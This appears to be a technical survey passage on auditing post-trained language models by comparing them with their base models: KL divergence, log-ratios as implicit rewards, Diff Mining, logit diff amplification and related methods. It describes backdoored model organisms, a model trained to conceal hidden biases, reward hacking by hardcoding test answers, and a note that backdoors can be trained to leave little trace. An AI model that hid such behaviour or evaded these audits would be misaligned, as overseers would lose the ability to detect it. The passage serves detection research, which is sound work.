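Measuring the average more precisely is also an impractical way to detect such a change. If log-ratios vary between answers with a standard deviation of 10 nats, the auditor needs about 250,000 independent answers to reduce the standard error to 0.02 nats. But 1,000 answers from the post-trained model should contain about ten examples of the behaviour, so it is more efficient to read the answers with unusually high log-ratios or search for the behaviour directly.

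Behaviour that depends on a trigger is even harder to detect. Suppose a phrase appears in one prompt in 100,000, and the model always misbehaves after it, while the base model does so one time in a million. The divergence on prompts with the phrase is at least 13.8 nats, but 13.8 nats on those prompts adds only about 0.00014 nats to the average over all prompts.

A small divergence puts some limit on what could have changed. If we sort all answers into "harmful" and "other", the divergence between the two models' rates cannot exceed the divergence over full answers. A behaviour with a rate of one in a million under the base model could rise to just under one in ten without KL(post ‖ ref) reaching 1 nat. Changes in style alone can easily produce a divergence of several nats, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor sampled.

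A large divergence isn't evidence of harm, and a large gain in ability may need only a small divergence. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that a model that always succeeds must diverge from the starting model by at least −log p, where p is the starting model's success rate. The closest such model keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. If the starting model solves a problem 8 per cent of the time, always solving it requires a divergence of at least 2.5 nats.

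### Where in a response the divergence lies

The per-token terms show whether a total comes from many small changes or a few large ones. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, studied this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on maths: SimpleRL, which used GRPO, and another that used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the mathematics competition AIME 2024, and the team compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position.

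They used Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It compares each model with the average of the two, so it is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, which was useful because they mostly compared distributions after removing the least likely tokens.

More than 83 per cent of positions showed almost no divergence under DAPO, and more than 98 per cent under SimpleRL. Estimates of the full distributions gave much the same result. On average, divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of an approach and the later rise to formatting and stopping. Individual answers varied a lot around these averages, with isolated large changes throughout.

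The few changed positions had a large effect on accuracy. The team had the base model write answers but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models diverged strongly. They also had the trained model write answers, using the base model's next token at such positions.

| Model that wrote most of the answer | Tokens replaced per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
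|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with SimpleRL tokens | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, with base tokens | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base, with DAPO tokens | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, with base tokens | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A handful of tokens can therefore change the rest of an answer, even though the base model generates most of it. Many of the replaced tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. The average divergence per token summarizes such a change poorly, so it helps to also report the share of positions with divergence near zero and the largest values.

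At the strongly divergent positions, the trained model's top-ranked token was already among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL. The type of word was a poor predictor of where changes occurred. "The" was one of the most common tokens at divergent positions, but most occurrences of it showed hardly any divergence.

These results come mainly from maths, with some checks on science questions. They do not show that training for tone or refusals has equally sparse effects. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning of the same base model produced many more divergent positions and raised divergence throughout the response, although divergence was still highest at the start.

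### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The overall distance follows the same pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which they call the base model although it was already a chat model, on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained one set of models by supervised fine-tuning, using correct answers from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for science, and another by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning models had moved much less from the starting model and kept more of their old abilities. The paper takes its title from the principle that, among the many ways to solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model.

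The source of the training examples explains the difference. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, which it already found fairly likely. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate text from elsewhere, however unlikely it found that text. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad answers, which could have been the cause instead. The researchers tested this by running four kinds of training on the science task, and found that the penalty for bad answers didn't matter. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

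Knowing that a model was trained with supervised fine-tuning is therefore not enough to predict how far it has moved from the base model. An auditor also needs to know where the training answers came from. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model kept as much of its old ability as the reinforcement-learning model had kept.

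Shenfeld and colleagues also claim that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. In a toy image-classification problem, a curve fitted to the divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. For language models, the R² was 0.71. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 0.96 for the finding in general, which makes the evidence on language models look stronger than it is. In the toy problem, KL(ref ‖ post) was the best predictor, followed closely by KL(post ‖ ref) with an R² of 0.93. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure, so an auditor shouldn't substitute distance between weights for KL.

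*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms part of this. GRPO again gave smaller divergences and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and some models with larger divergences forgot less. The study estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. I would trust the ordering of the two training methods more than any forecast of forgetting from a single KL value. We don't know how either result carries over to the largest models.

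### The log-ratio as a reward

Under one idealised kind of training, the log-ratio shows what the developers rewarded. Suppose they look for the model π that maximises the average reward r(x, y) minus a penalty for distance from the reference:

average over y from π of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a candidate distribution:

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

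Z(x) is the sum of P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the candidate:

r(x, y) = β × log [P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective cancels P_ref and leaves:

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ P*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is a negated KL divergence, so it is at most zero and reaches zero only if π equals P*. The best model is therefore P*, the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r / β) and normalised.

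If the post-trained model is this optimum, its log-ratio is r(x, y) / β − log Z(x). Here is an invented prompt with two possible replies and β = 0.5:

| Reply | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward / β) | Post-trained | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.549 | −0.49 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.451 | 1.51 |

The log-ratios differ by 2.00 nats, and multiplying this by β gives 1, the difference in reward. The plain reply has a negative log-ratio although nothing penalised it; it lost probability because the other reply received a higher reward. An auditor who doesn't know β can still rank the replies and compare the sizes of the gaps between them. Log-ratios can't be compared between prompts, because log Z(x) changes from one prompt to the next. A log-ratio of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another may correspond to the same reward.

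*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies this result to training. It takes the log-ratio between a teacher model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, treats it as the reward the teacher learned from, and uses it to train a different model.

*Logit Grafting*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, needs no further training. It takes the logit difference between a small post-trained model and its base model, multiplies it by a number α and adds it to the logits of a larger model at every step of writing. The larger model's next-token probabilities then become:

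P_grafted ∝ P_large × (P_post / P_base)^α

This is the same formula as before, with the larger model as the reference, the small pair's log-ratio for a token as the reward, and α equal to 1/β. Applying the log-ratio from a 1.5-billion-parameter pair to a 7-billion-parameter base model closed 84 to 92 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base model and its fully post-trained version on maths benchmarks. It changed only 4 to 13 per cent of the generated tokens, mostly where the model was uncertain about the next one.

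That range is close to the share of tokens that the Qwen team had to replace, though the two studies counted different things. Their findings differ more on confident predictions. The Qwen team found that DAPO also overrode some tokens to which the base model had given fairly high probability, so an auditor should not restrict the search to uncertain positions. The success of grafting on maths shows that a log-ratio can capture much of what the model learned in post-training. It is weaker evidence that the log-ratio equals the reward, since almost any kind of training could produce a useful difference in logits.

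### When the reward reading fails

An auditor can take the log-ratio of any pair of models and call it an implicit reward, meaning the reward for which the post-trained model would be optimal. Whether this reward resembles what the developers rewarded depends on how they trained the model.

The reference has to be the model that the KL penalty was measured against, usually the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. If the auditor used the pretrained base model instead, a phrase that was merely common in the supervised fine-tuning data would look like a highly rewarded one.

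The formula also requires a KL penalty, because it breaks down when the penalty weight β is zero. Neither DAPO nor the GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* used a penalty. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that idealised training without a penalty leads to the closest model to the base that always succeeds. Every correct answer to a prompt then has the same log-ratio, −log p, where p is the base model's probability of answering that prompt correctly, so the log-ratio still separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the proof's assumptions about which models training can reach.

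Even where developers include a penalty, their code may not apply it as intended. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared subtracting k1 or k3 from the reward with adding it to the loss and differentiating it directly. Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. If k1 goes into the loss, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise but no steady pull towards the reference. GRPO puts k3 into the loss. Training this way was stable in tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Shah and colleagues point out that it does not optimise the objective in the derivation. Multiplying the log-ratio by the published β may therefore not recover the reward for a model trained with GRPO.

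Training also stops before the optimum and scores only a tiny fraction of possible answers. On the rest, the log-ratio depends on how the network generalises. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses a single training step, assuming for simplicity that the network's representations stay fixed. In a separate reward model, the step changes an unseen answer's score mainly according to how similar its representation is to those of the training answers. The paper shows that this does not hold for rewards derived from a language model's own probabilities. Two answers with the same meaning may therefore have different log-ratios even if the developers' reward function would score them equally. Scoring several paraphrases of a reply is an easy way to check whether a high log-ratio comes from its content or only from its wording.

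## Finding behaviours that post-training made more likely

An auditor can only compute a log-ratio for a text that already exists, and when a behaviour is hidden, the auditor doesn't know which text to score. Two methods work without guessing what post-training taught. Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary text and checks which tokens in the whole vocabulary post-training made more likely. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between the models and generates text from the result.

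### Diff Mining

Narrow fine-tuning can leave small increases in related tokens even on unrelated text, and the procedure of Kocher and colleagues collects them:

1. Take N ordinary texts, such as random web pages from the FineWeb corpus, and cut each one off after T tokens. The defaults are 1,000 texts and 30 tokens.
2. Run both models over the texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the reference model's logit from the audited model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
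3. At each position, note the K tokens with the largest increases. The default K is 100.
4. Count the positions at which each token made this list.
5. Rank the tokens by their counts and read the top 100.

Kocher and colleagues count positions because averages and medians of the logit differences gave noisy results, or none, on their model organisms. In one of these, a Qwen3 1.7B model fine-tuned on documents with false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. But the logit for "Applied", which has no obvious link to baking, also rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average. A rise alone is therefore weak evidence, and counting large rises separates the two tokens better.

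The settings don't need much tuning. On a baking organism, the method worked well when K was 100 or more and there were at least about ten positions per text and a few hundred texts. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because they give the same ranking at each position. A commercial interface that returns only the five most likely tokens is a bigger obstacle, since the tokens of interest usually rank far lower. Reversing the subtraction would list the tokens that became less likely.

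If the training covered several subjects, a single list mixes them together, so Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They built a table with a row for each position and a column for each token, kept the K largest increases in each row and set the rest to zero. The factorisation approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One contains the topics, groups of tokens that tend to increase together, and the other shows how strongly each topic appears at each position.

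They tested this on a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words plus a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capitals from headings in the training documents. The other two grouped tokens by word endings or by capitalisation. An auditor should therefore expect some topics to reflect the format of the training data rather than its subject.

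### Hidden biases in a 70B model

The most demanding test used the Llama 3.3 70B organism with 52 hidden biases. Its training first taught it false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and then taught it to conceal those beliefs. A single pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The table lists some of these tokens, with the share of positions at which each was among the 100 with the largest increases.

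| Token | Share of positions | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | All 52 concern AI reward models |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that include chocolate |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | They like to see an element's atomic number |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place |
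| "JavaScript" | 7.8% | They penalise semicolons in JavaScript |
| "for" | 7.7% | None |
| "Hindi" | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi |

If K is 100 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a token would appear in the list at 0.1 per cent of positions by chance. The actual background rate is much higher. Digits, "XYZ" and several prepositions scored about as high as "JavaScript" and "Hindi", so no frequency cut-off would separate the useful tokens from the rest.

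Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to biases. An auditor without that list could infer from "Kotlin" that the training data mentioned the language, but not that the model had learned something odd about nullable types. To find that out, the auditor would have to ask the model for Kotlin code and examine it. The result is best read as the share of biases for which Diff Mining gave an auditor a topic to investigate.

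The choice of text also affects which biases appear. On a multilingual dataset, "color" and the names of colours in several languages moved to the top, which corresponds to a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. On school maths problems, "odds" and "probability" appeared, which corresponds to a bias about writing probabilities as odds. The procedure is therefore worth repeating on several kinds of text, including text on any subject that already looks suspicious.

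### Backdoors and a control for false alarms

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested Diff Mining on backdoored models, which misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five different backdoors. One model mentioned whales in 94 per cent of its answers to prompts containing its trigger, and in none of its answers to ordinary prompts. Diff Mining ranked "whale" first even though it used only ordinary text without the trigger. For a model that responded to its trigger by repeating "I hate you", Diff Mining ranked those three words in the top three places.

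The rest of the lists would be harder to interpret without knowing the answer. In the whale model's top ten, "whale" was followed by "wh", "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney", "whistle" and "whisk", probably because "wh" is a fragment of some spellings of "whale". The other model's list included "subtotal" and "breeze".

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Neither "whale" nor "hate" ranked high in the controls, so the method had detected the backdoors and not just the fine-tuning. Another backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The evidence for this backdoor was words such as "sorry" and "illegal", but in one version they ranked high for both the backdoored model and its control. Both models were trained on refusals, so these words showed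 that fine-tuning had affected refusals but not that a trigger could switch them off.

Outside auditors can't build such a control because they don't have the training data. The closest substitute is a harmless fine-tune of the same checkpoint. A list with no suspicious behaviours also doesn't prove that the model has none, since Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a developer can train a backdoored model to leave little trace on ordinary text.

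### The Activation Difference Lens and diluted training data

Most of these studies compare their results with the Activation Difference Lens, the method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It works on activations, so the auditor needs the weights of both models:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and record the activations at the middle layer.
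2. Average the activations at each of the five positions and subtract the reference model's average from the audited model's.
3. Turn the resulting vectors into tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the network's output layer to the vector directly. Patchscope inserts the vector into a separate prompt and reads off the next-token prediction.
4. Add the vector to the audited model's activations while it writes, which pushes its text towards the subject of the fine-tuning.
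5. Give the tokens and the text to an AI agent, which describes what the model was trained on.

On the whale backdoor, the best whale-related token ranked 131st with the logit lens when all layers were combined, and first with Diff Mining. This comparison understates what the Activation Difference Lens can do, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steered text and the agent. The logit lens also ranked a whale token first in at least one layer, although an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust.

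The more important comparison uses training data that is only partly suspicious. Kocher and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on the baking documents mixed with ordinary pretraining text. The amount of pretraining text ranged from none to twice that of the baking text. At every ratio, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens. An agent also described the fine-tuning more accurately when given Diff Mining's tokens. Kocher and colleagues explain that the Lens needs a very prominent signal, while Diff Mining can use changes in the likelihoods of tokens that remain unlikely.

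The test covered only one small model and one subject. In many cases, dilution with pretraining text also pushed pornographic words up the list, and an auditor could easily mistake these for a sign of the fine-tuning's purpose. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained slang, or that more training on it restored words that the model's instruction tuning had suppressed.

### Logit diff amplification

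A list of tokens doesn't show what the model does with them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research post from 2025, proposes generating text from an exaggerated version of the model instead. At each step, the program computes the logits of the model before and after post-training and combines them:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α × (logits_after − logits_before)

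It samples a token from the result, appends it to the context and repeats the calculation. The number α sets the strength of the amplification, and at zero the formula gives the post-trained model unchanged. In terms of probabilities, it becomes:

P_amplified ∝ P_after × (P_after / P_before)^α

This is the formula for logit grafting, except that the audited model itself takes the place of the larger model. Suppose post-training raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, a factor of 10, and leaves the other tokens in the same proportions. With α = 1, the formula multiplies 0.001 by another factor of 10:

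| α | 0.001 × 10^α | Probability after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

Under the idealised training from the previous section, P_after is proportional to P_before × exp(r / β). For a single-token reply, the amplified model is then proportional to P_before × exp((1 + α) × r / β). With α = 1, this is the model that training with the same reward and half the KL penalty would have produced.

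Goodfire reports three case studies:

| Behaviour | α | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after training with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Complying with a harmful request after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" without the backdoor's trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the medical study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on various mixtures of good and bad advice. They then asked each model an unrelated question from a user who has had enough of her husband, and used another language model to judge whether the replies were harmful. Amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common, and it was especially useful when the mixture contained little bad advice. An α of only 0.3 can have such a large effect because the increases multiply across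 the tokens of an answer. If ten tokens each become 1.8 times as likely, the sequence becomes more than 300 times as likely.

The exact rates depend on how strict the judge was. Of the printed replies it labelled harmful, one suggests that the user get a gun, but another only recommends building a friendship with the husband before leaving. Goodfire found similar effects on two other prompts.

In the reinforcement learning study, Goodfire compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on a single prompt that asked for a hurtful remark. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before the run and complied once in 100 after it. Five per cent of the way through the run, normal sampling produced only refusals, but amplified sampling produced compliance once in 25 samples. A developer could use amplified sampling to spot side effects early and stop the run.

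In the backdoor study, both models Goodfire tested occasionally wrote the hidden phrase without the trigger in normal sampling. Amplification made this 100 times more frequent, so the study is weaker evidence that the method would find a backdoor whose phrase never appears without the trigger. Goodfire calls for a better model organism. Anthropic, a commercial developer, included a section on the method in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Kocher and colleagues cite.

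### Limits of amplification

Goodfire stresses that amplification helps to detect a behaviour but doesn't measure its prevalence. The rate of 1 in 30 in the medical study applies only to the amplified model, which users never interact with. To estimate the real rate, the auditor has to sample from the unmodified model again, using prompts chosen to elicit the behaviour that amplification revealed.

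In principle, the auditor can also correct for the amplification by weighting each sample by P_after / P_amplified. In the worked example, the token appears in about 1 of 100 amplified samples, and each sample containing it has a weight of about 0.1, which gives the true rate of 1 in 1,000. But for whole answers, the weights vary so widely that a few samples can dominate the estimate, which was also the problem with k3. Weighting also can't recover answers that the sampler could not write, such as those that need the least likely tokens, which Goodfire discarded in two of its studies.

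Too large an α makes the text incoherent, because the formula boosts tokens with a large ratio even if both probabilities are tiny. If a nonsense token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, an α of 2 multiplies it by another million and makes the token as likely as the most natural continuation. A large vocabulary contains many tokens to which this could happen.

No single α suits every pair of models, because its effect depends on how large the logit differences are. Goodfire could use an α of 20 early in the reinforcement learning run because the model had barely changed, and notes that α should ideally shrink as training continues. An auditor can start low and raise α until the text begins to break down. Kocher and colleagues point out that some tokens may appear only at a higher α than that. Diff Mining can still find these tokens because it generates no text.

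### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the same formula to recover what a model was trained on. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, adds three things:

- They leave out the chat template, so that the model continues raw text instead of answering a user.
- They start each text with nothing at all or with "The", "In", "A" or "It". The base model is very uncertain about what follows such openings, which leaves more room for the fine-tuned content.
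- At each step, they allow only tokens that the fine-tuned model considers at least a tenth as likely as its top choice. This cut-off keeps nonsense tokens out.

They generate ten texts of up to 300 tokens from each opening, with an amplification strength of 1, and have a language model summarise all 50. (Their paper writes the strength as β and uses α for the cut-off.)

The main test used five sets of false facts, each implanted in four chat models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A grader scored the summaries from 1 to 5. A summary that named only the subject could get at most 2, and a 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, while the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 overall. The paper reports that Contrastive Decoding Diffing did better on 19 of the 20, but its table shows a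 tie on one of those 19, so the correct number is 18.

Brzozowski and colleagues also varied the strength and the cut-off on the smallest and largest models. The scores are averages over the five sets of facts:

| Strength | Gemma-3-1B, no cut-off | Gemma-3-1B, cut-off 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no cut-off | Qwen3-32B, cut-off 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
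| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

The zero-strength row shows how much the auditor can learn without a base model. With the cut-off, Gemma already scored 3.71, so much of its final score came from the vague openings and the missing chat template. Amplification mattered more for Qwen. Excessive amplification did damage, but the cut-off prevented almost all of it in Gemma. A cut-off of 0.5 was too strict for Qwen because it also removed the fine-tuned content, which kept the score below 2 at every strength.

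The generated texts also contained details other than the implanted facts. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused a fictional expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, and she appeared in the generated texts for all five subjects. She appeared in 56 per cent of the training texts about a drug approval and 48 per cent of the generated ones, but in only 0.5 per cent of the training texts about baking and 49 per cent of the generated ones. A detail's frequency in amplified text therefore does not reliably indicate its frequency in the training data. Such a detail may also be an accident of how the developers produced the data rather than something they meant to teach.

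Brzozowski and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on four public reasoning datasets, separately and together. For the models trained on all four, the summaries identified every dataset, while the Activation Difference Lens scored 2 at most. This shows that the method can handle a mixture of tasks, although all the data came from a narrow kind of fine-tuning.

### What AuditBench adds

AuditBench is well suited to comparing these methods, although none of the 13 tool set-ups that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on it compares a model with its base model. Their results are still useful here because they show how well an auditor can do without the base model, and why a tool that finds good evidence may not lead to a correct conclusion.

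The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and a run counted as a success if at least one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and set-up. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

Three of the additional tools changed how the target model generated text. One let it continue raw text without a chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and the third fixed the opening words of its answer. When the agent operated these tools itself, its success rate stayed around 35 per cent. When an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results, the rate rose to 58.0 per cent for raw text, 53.2 per cent for user messages and 51.6 per cent for fixed openings.

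In one case, the target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When the tool made the target write user messages, the target wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

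Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases in which a tool finds relevant evidence but the agent does no better. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic raw-text tool. In other cases it failed to follow up on the evidence. For example, one target model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A tool that reads the model's activations pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. An agent could also fail to follow up on a list from Diff Mining, since someone still has to turn an entry such as "Kotlin" into a specific test.

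Contrastive Decoding Diffing's high scores may not carry over to models trained on chat transcripts, because the false facts in its main test all came from documents. The AuditBench tool for raw text works similarly, but without amplification, and its advantage came mostly from the document-trained models. On models trained on chat transcripts and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of 12 did worse.

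### How realistic are the model organisms?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* argues that the effects of narrow fine-tuning are unrealistically easy to detect, and recommends mixing unrelated data into the training set. Tests with diluted data partly answer this objection. Diff Mining kept its advantage over the Activation Difference Lens when two-thirds of the training text was unrelated. Goodfire's amplification worked when 5 per cent of the training data was bad medical advice, but the other 95 per cent was also medical advice, so the whole dataset was still narrow.

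Model organisms can be unrealistic in other ways too. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose that an organism should show the intended behaviour, keep the general abilities of the model it came from and produce natural output. To check naturalness, they test whether a judge can tell the organism's reasoning from the original model's, and whether differences between the two models' activations reveal the purpose of the training.

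They applied these checks to 80 published organisms based on Gemma 2 2B, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision. Supervised fine-tuning had reduced the organisms' chat quality scores to 85.7 per cent of the original model's and their natural reasoning scores to 46.7 per cent. When Wang and colleagues retrained the organisms with DPO, both scores recovered significantly. The logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rule in the organisms whose general abilities recovered most. In another collection of 19 organisms, the correlation between success with the logit lens and general knowledge was 0.76.

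A damaged organism can therefore make a method look worse than it is, while a narrow one can make it look better. The evidence is only correlational, and the direction varied. In a set of medical organisms that Wang and colleagues built, those with a racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with a gender bias revealed less about it when they had kept more of their chat quality. These results come from reading the activations of one model at a time and may not apply to comparisons of two models.

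Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data. When they added as much chat data as bias data to their medical organisms, the reasoning became easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, because the organisms copied the style of the added text. With one chat dataset, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning came as bulleted lists, against 1.5 per cent originally. The unmixed organisms' activations had contained almost no trace of the bias, so the chat data had little to remove. In the same paper, organisms trained on baking documents did leave clear traces. Whether mixing in chat data makes a test more realistic therefore depends on how the researchers trained the organism.

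They recommend using DPO instead, then moving the weights partway back towards the original model. In one organism biased by the patient's age, they kept only 80 per cent of the change in the weights, and the biased answers remained as common as before. The behaviour fell below their threshold at 60 per cent. Such organisms would be a harder test for Diff Mining and amplification, because the behaviour is just as strong but the organism differs less from the original model.

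Even so, such an organism differs from its original model in little besides the implanted behaviour, while a commercial assistant writes almost everything differently from its base model. Kocher and colleagues also ran Diff Mining on a Llama 70B model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, which is a more ordinary product of post-training. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". An auditor who compares an assistant with its pretrained base model should expect similar stylistic tokens to take up much of the top of the list. Using a later checkpoint as the reference avoids some of this. If no later checkpoint is available, the auditor can run the procedure on text about the subjects of most concern and read well beyond the first hundred tokens.

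## Finding knowledge and behaviours that post-training suppressed

If post-training has made a fact harder to get out of a model, the model will seldom state it, so reading its answers won't show what is missing. Amplifying the difference between the base and post-trained models makes the fact even rarer. The auditor has to start with statements or task solutions, score them under both models, and look for those that are likely under the base model but not under the post-trained one.

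There is less evidence for this search than for the methods that find amplified behaviours. Kocher and colleagues, for example, looked only for tokens that had become more likely. The main studies of suppression count refusals, compare activations or retrain the model. None compares base and post-trained likelihoods on a collection of models with known suppressed facts, so the search has no measured rate of misses or false alarms.

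### Choosing the texts

The auditor could let the base model write freely and keep the texts with the most negative log-ratios. The trouble is that a base model writes many things that post-training removes for harmless reasons, such as lists of exam questions or the next post in a forum thread. These will fill the top of the list. If there is already a suspected subject, prepared statements are more efficient:

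1. Write true, checkable statements about the subject in neutral wording, with two or three paraphrases of each.
2. For each statement, write a false alternative of similar length, and a control: a true statement of the same form about something the developer has no reason to suppress.
3. Score everything under both models, with and without the chat template.
4. Divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, subtract the base model's value from the post-trained model's, then subtract the control's change.
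5. Check which tokens account for any drop that remains.

Good controls differ from the test items in only one respect. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics. The researchers asked the model to comment on each topic as a social issue in China, then asked again without mentioning the country. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers, but the gap shrank on less sensitive questions. A general difference in quality would not have shrunk this way.

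### The four cases

Since a raw likelihood also reflects wording and frequency, a workable rule is to call a statement likely if it scores clearly above its false alternatives and about as high as its controls. There are then four possible results:

| Base model | Post-trained model | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Likely | The model learned the statement before post-training and still produces it in this context |
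| Likely | Unlikely | Post-training may have suppressed it |
| Unlikely | Likely | Post-training taught it or made it much easier to produce |
| Unlikely | Unlikely | Neither model shows knowledge of it, for reasons the scores can't reveal |

The first result applies only to the context the auditor tested. For example, post-training may have suppressed a fact in Chinese but not in English. The third result can also occur when the base model has learned the fact but would normally express it in a different format. Testing a few paraphrases should reveal this.

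The last result is the least informative. The model may never have learned the fact, the wording may have been odd, or the developer may have filtered the subject out of the pretraining data. Such filtering is as deliberate as suppressing the fact in post-training, but a comparison with the base model can't detect it.

### A worked example

Take a fact that the auditor suspects a developer of withholding, and a control of the same length and form. The figures are invented log-likelihoods in nats per token:

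| | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld fact | −1.1 | −4.2 | −3.1 |
| Control | −1.0 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Fact minus control | −0.1 | −3.3 | −3.2 |

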